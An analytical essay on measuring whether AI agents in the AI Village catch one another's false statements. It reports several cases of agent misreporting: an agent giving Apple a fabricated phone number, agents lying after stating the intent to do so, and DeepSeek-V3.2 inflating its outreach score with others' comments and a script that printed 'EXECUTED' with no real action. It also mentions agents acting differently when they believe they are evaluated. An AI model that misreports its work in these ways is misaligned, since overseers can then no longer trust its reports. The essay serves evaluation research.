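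Human messages also affect the count. The staff say one reason they step in is that the agents have strayed very far from the goal, so agents may get the least time to catch their largest shared mistakes on their own. Outsiders can still email the agents, although Binksmith says this is infrequent and the agents often don't read the messages. Since the summer of 2026, a side Village of 11 agents has also been open to humans. Comparing it with the main group might help to show what human messages change, if the two groups' models overlap.

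### The case for studying agents in the field

The cases still have value. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends small studies of agents doing long, messy tasks in the real world. Ordinary tests are limited to tasks that a computer can grade and that somebody thought of in advance. Case studies can reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for, such as an agent believing in a colleague's alumni Slack.

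Their own example involves a smaller fabrication. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later. A test that recorded only the outcome would have counted this as a success. But when the researchers read the logs, they found that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number. It could have asked them for one, as it did when it couldn't find its login details. They suspect their instructions contributed, since they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help.

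Kapoor and colleagues caution that results in such studies may vary more between runs than between agents, so a handful of runs isn't enough to rank agents. A success under good conditions shows what an agent can do, but not how reliably it does it. These limits matter here because we already know that agents from different developers can catch each other's mistakes, but not how reliably they do. An analyst reading logs may also miss things, since the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

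They told their agent that it was under evaluation. They argue that this doesn't matter much for a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can publish one. It matters more for honesty and diligence. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. An agent that thinks somebody is grading it may check its colleagues' work more carefully than it would in an office.

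Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers record every human intervention, with its time and reason. Their paper, which Tekofsky co-authored, shows the need for such records, because its survey of earlier studies lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only", although viewers could write in the chat for the first few months and the staff still send messages. The paper also recommends having a second agent watch the first in real time, and suggests that it might have flagged the Village's unsolicited emails. That assumes the watcher would do better than the agents that were already sharing a chat with the senders.

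### The chimpanzee problem

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise the use of anecdotes in research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

In the best-known anecdote from that work, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers recorded such combinations but didn't work out how often apt ones would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He had hoped to show that Nim could use language, but he found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding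 for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

A catch in the Village could be a coincidence, like "water bird". An agent that disputes many statements will sometimes be right, and a reader who sees only those cases will think it checks well. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. It takes a pattern over many points to tell whether the player is cheating or misjudged the ball. Similarly, when one GPT agent lets another's false claim pass, it might have trusted a similar model or been busy with something else.

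They anticipate the objection that anecdotes are good enough for worst-case risks, and reply that nobody can judge how large a risk is without knowing whether the behaviour recurs. They still think examples are useful if researchers add how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. This is compatible with the defence of field studies, since field cases suggest which failures are worth counting. Two of the institute's researchers, Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, co-wrote both papers.

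### A claim that counting overturned

AI Digest has done one large count of its own, a review of 109,000 reasoning summaries from the Village. It found 64 cases in which an agent's reasoning stated an intention to lie and the agent then did so, for example by reporting fake web addresses or actions it never took. Before the review, the staff hadn't noticed a single such "smoking gun", Tekofsky wrote near the end of 2025, though the Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours.

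That is about 5.9 cases per 10,000 summaries, or one in 1,700. At that rate, a reader of 1,000 randomly chosen summaries would have a 56% chance of finding no cases, and would need to read about 5,100 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. So the staff could easily have read a lot of the record and honestly reported that they had seen no cases.

Part of the change may have another cause. The Village had hosted 19 models by the end of the year, and some of the 64 cases may have happened after Tekofsky's first article. Her review of the year gives no error rate for the search. With so many summaries, a method that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 would produce about 54 false cases, so it matters whether somebody checked each of the 64 by hand. Summerfield and colleagues caution more generally that the reasoning a model writes out may only partly reflect what determined its answer.

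The figure also covers a narrow kind of falsehood. Most of the Claude agents' emails contained false statements, but Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie behind them. False statements are therefore much more common in the Village than 6 in 10,000. Other agents can't read an agent's reasoning, so these statements are what they would have to catch.

### What the released data contain

In 2026, AI Digest made nearly the whole record of the Village available to researchers who apply for access. Its description of the data gives these sizes, which grow as the Village runs.

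| Part of the record | Approximate size | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 123,000 | Who made a claim and who objected |
| Timeline of events | 233,000 | Which agents were active at the time |
| Turns at the computer, most with screenshots | 1.14 million | Whether the claim was true |
| Memory entries | 165,000 | Whether the claim outlasted its correction |
| Model-written summaries | 800 | Where to start looking |

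Under the heading "Agents misreport", the description warns researchers to treat an agent's account as a claim and check it against the screenshots. The release leaves out the logs of the exact prompts each model received, although AI Digest may give them to vetted researchers separately. Without those logs, a researcher can only infer from the timeline whether a particular agent's prompt included a false message.

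AI Digest includes a sample program that counts how often agents use the word "genuinely". The Claude agents' total was 2.3 times that of all the other agents combined. This doesn't show that an individual Claude message is more likely to contain the word, because that depends on how many messages each group posted. Counts of caught mistakes need a denominator for the same reason.

When AI Village announced the release, it suggested that researchers find out which agents over-report success the most, and asked to hear about null results too. That request is sensible, because uninteresting findings usually go unpublished. AI Village also recommended Anthropic's Claude Code for analysing the data. Using it to count how often agents catch each other's mistakes needs some care, because Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models that resemble them, and many of the agents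 are Claudes.

Most analyses published so far reconstruct single episodes, such as floomf2653's account of the supposed impersonator. Claude Fable 5.1's study of the logs was broader, but it mainly covered how the agents worked and whether their own claims held up. In August 2026, AI Village's staff wrote that it "would be interesting to explore" whether a mixed group resists some forms of cheating because its agents can catch one another.

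### Auditing one agent's score

*An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) shows how an agent's claims can be checked against the record. In the summer and autumn of 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build as many good relationships as it could with agents outside the Village, and it gave itself a score for this. The audit compares the agent's reports with its logs and with GitHub, where it was supposedly commenting on software projects. The audit was published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run publication, and judged by a Claude model.

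On 17 September, DeepSeek's score rose from 35 to 98.2 in under four hours, although its logs show no outside reply in that time. It had given itself credit for seven comments that two other accounts had written on 14 and 15 September. On 16 September, it reported posting to a project called ForwardDiff.jl, but the log contains the words "EXECUTING NOW" and no request to GitHub. A monitoring program likewise printed "EXECUTED" because the script included a command to print that word.

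So a log can contain both independent evidence, such as GitHub's reply to a program, and the agent's own claims, such as text printed by a script it wrote. A reviewer who looked only for a log entry that matched the report would have passed the ForwardDiff.jl post. This might help explain why Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 found no contradicted claims in their sample, although nobody has checked whether the sample included a case like this.

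GitHub may not hold a complete record of what the agents posted. DeepSeek's logs link to three comments that it apparently did post, but all three links now lead to a "not found" page. The Stochastic Parrot does not establish who removed the comments or why. A page missing in October is therefore weak evidence about whether a comment was there in September.

AI Digest's profile of DeepSeek-V3.2 supports the main finding, but the two accounts differ on some details. The audit describes the GitHub work as assigned to the agent, while the profile describes it as self-directed. The profile's version fits the stated goal better. In the profile, the seven comments that Claude Opus 4.8 looked for didn't exist, while the audit found seven real comments by other people. These could be different sets of seven, or Opus 4.8 may have looked only for comments from DeepSeek's account.

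The third difference matters most for counting. According to the audit's plain-language summary, DeepSeek corrected itself, but according to AI Digest's profile, Opus 4.8 made the check. Only the second version is a cross-developer catch. Both may be partly right, if Opus 4.8 raised the problem and DeepSeek then cut its own score. Claude models helped write both accounts, so their agreement on the main finding is not fully independent. The timestamped chat messages from that week would be the best evidence of who raised the problem first.

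### How to count catches

A count would start with false statements, not known catches. Researchers would sample chat messages at random, pick out the checkable claims, and compare each one with screenshots, logs or public pages from the time. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) shows one way to sample. It groups 345,667 recorded runs by AI agents by model, task and scaffold, then takes at most 30 from each group. In the Village, a similar cap would keep an agent as talkative as DeepSeek-V3.2 from dominating the sample. The paper's own data can't show whether agents catch each other's mistakes, because it excludes all runs with more than one agent.

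Finding 320 false statements would take a lot of work. If one checkable claim in 20 is false, researchers would have to check about 6,400 claims, which would take more than 500 hours at five minutes each. A model could screen the claims first, but researchers would still need to check a random sample of those it passed to estimate how many false ones it missed. They could also use the true claims to measure how often agents dispute something that is right.

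For each false statement, the researchers would list every agent that was in the room and active before the message dropped out of view. They would record whether each one ignored, repeated or challenged the statement, and what evidence any challenger used. If a human stepped in or the author withdrew the claim, the observation would end there, and the other agents' silence wouldn't count against them. The people or models coding the responses shouldn't see the agents' names, in case expectations about certain model families bias the coding.

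Comparisons between families have to account for how many agents of each kind had the chance to object. Suppose a room produces 100 false statements, each seen by five agents from the author's family and nine from other companies. The first group catches 10 and the second catches 18, so 64% of the catches are cross-developer. But the first group had 500 chances to object and the second had 900, so both groups caught mistakes at the same rate of 2%.

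Agents also differ in how often they speak up. Researchers could allow for this by comparing how the same agent responds to agents from different developers, for example by checking whether GPT-5.4 challenges false statements from Claude agents more often than false statements from other OpenAI agents. They would need data from #rest, or from weeks when all the agents shared a room, because #best normally has only one model from each company.

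### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose that researchers draw 20 false statements at random and find that agents caught three of them. The catch rate in the sample is 15%. A common way to estimate the range of true rates that fit such a result is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the rate in the sample (0.15), n is the number of cases (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 5% to 36%. Twenty cases are therefore too few to distinguish a group that misses nearly all of its mistakes from one that catches a third of them.

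Comparing two groups takes many more. Suppose that agents really catch 30% of false statements by their own family and 45% of those by other families. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a study needs about this many statements in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160

That assumes the statements are independent, and in the Village they aren't. If the 160 statements came from 16 agents with ten each, and statements by the same agent had a correlation of 0.1 in whether somebody caught them, the sample would carry as much information as about 84 independent statements. The study would then need roughly 300 statements per group. Even with thousands of statements, it would cover only one copy of most models and fewer than ten developers.

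### Why an interval doesn't repair a hand-picked sample

The same formula would give a misleadingly precise interval for the cases that AI Digest and others have written about, because it allows for luck in a random draw but not for how people chose the cases.

Suppose that the Village's agents make 1,000 false statements and catch 100 of them, a true rate of 10%. Suppose also that writers hear about one in five catches, because a catch leaves a visible exchange in the chat, but only one in a hundred of the false statements that nobody challenged. They would then know of 20 catches and nine misses, a catch rate of 69% with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 83%. Ten times as much material chosen in the same way would narrow the interval to between 63% and 74%, which still excludes the true rate.

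The bias could also go the other way if writers preferred disasters. If they heard about one in 20 misses but only one in 50 catches, they would have 45 misses and two catches, a catch rate of 4%. Both kinds of selection probably affect the published cases from the Village, and nobody knows which is stronger.

Planting mistakes would avoid this problem, because the researchers would know about every one. *ReCast* (2026) uses AFTraj-2K, a collection of 2,276 recorded runs by groups of agents, 1,114 of which failed. In some of the failures, the people who built the collection had changed one agent's step on purpose, so they knew which agent had gone wrong and when. In the others, several models had to propose and verify where the decisive mistake was.

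Those runs average 11.5 turns, far too short to test whether a false belief survives several rounds of memory consolidation. AI Digest could try the same thing in a copy of the Village that runs for weeks. It could insert the same false sentence into a message from a randomly chosen agent and record which agents object. Because the agent would be chosen at random, differences in the kinds of mistakes that Claude, GPT and Gemini agents make would not distort the comparison. Planted mistakes might still be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the random sample of real mistakes would remain necessary.
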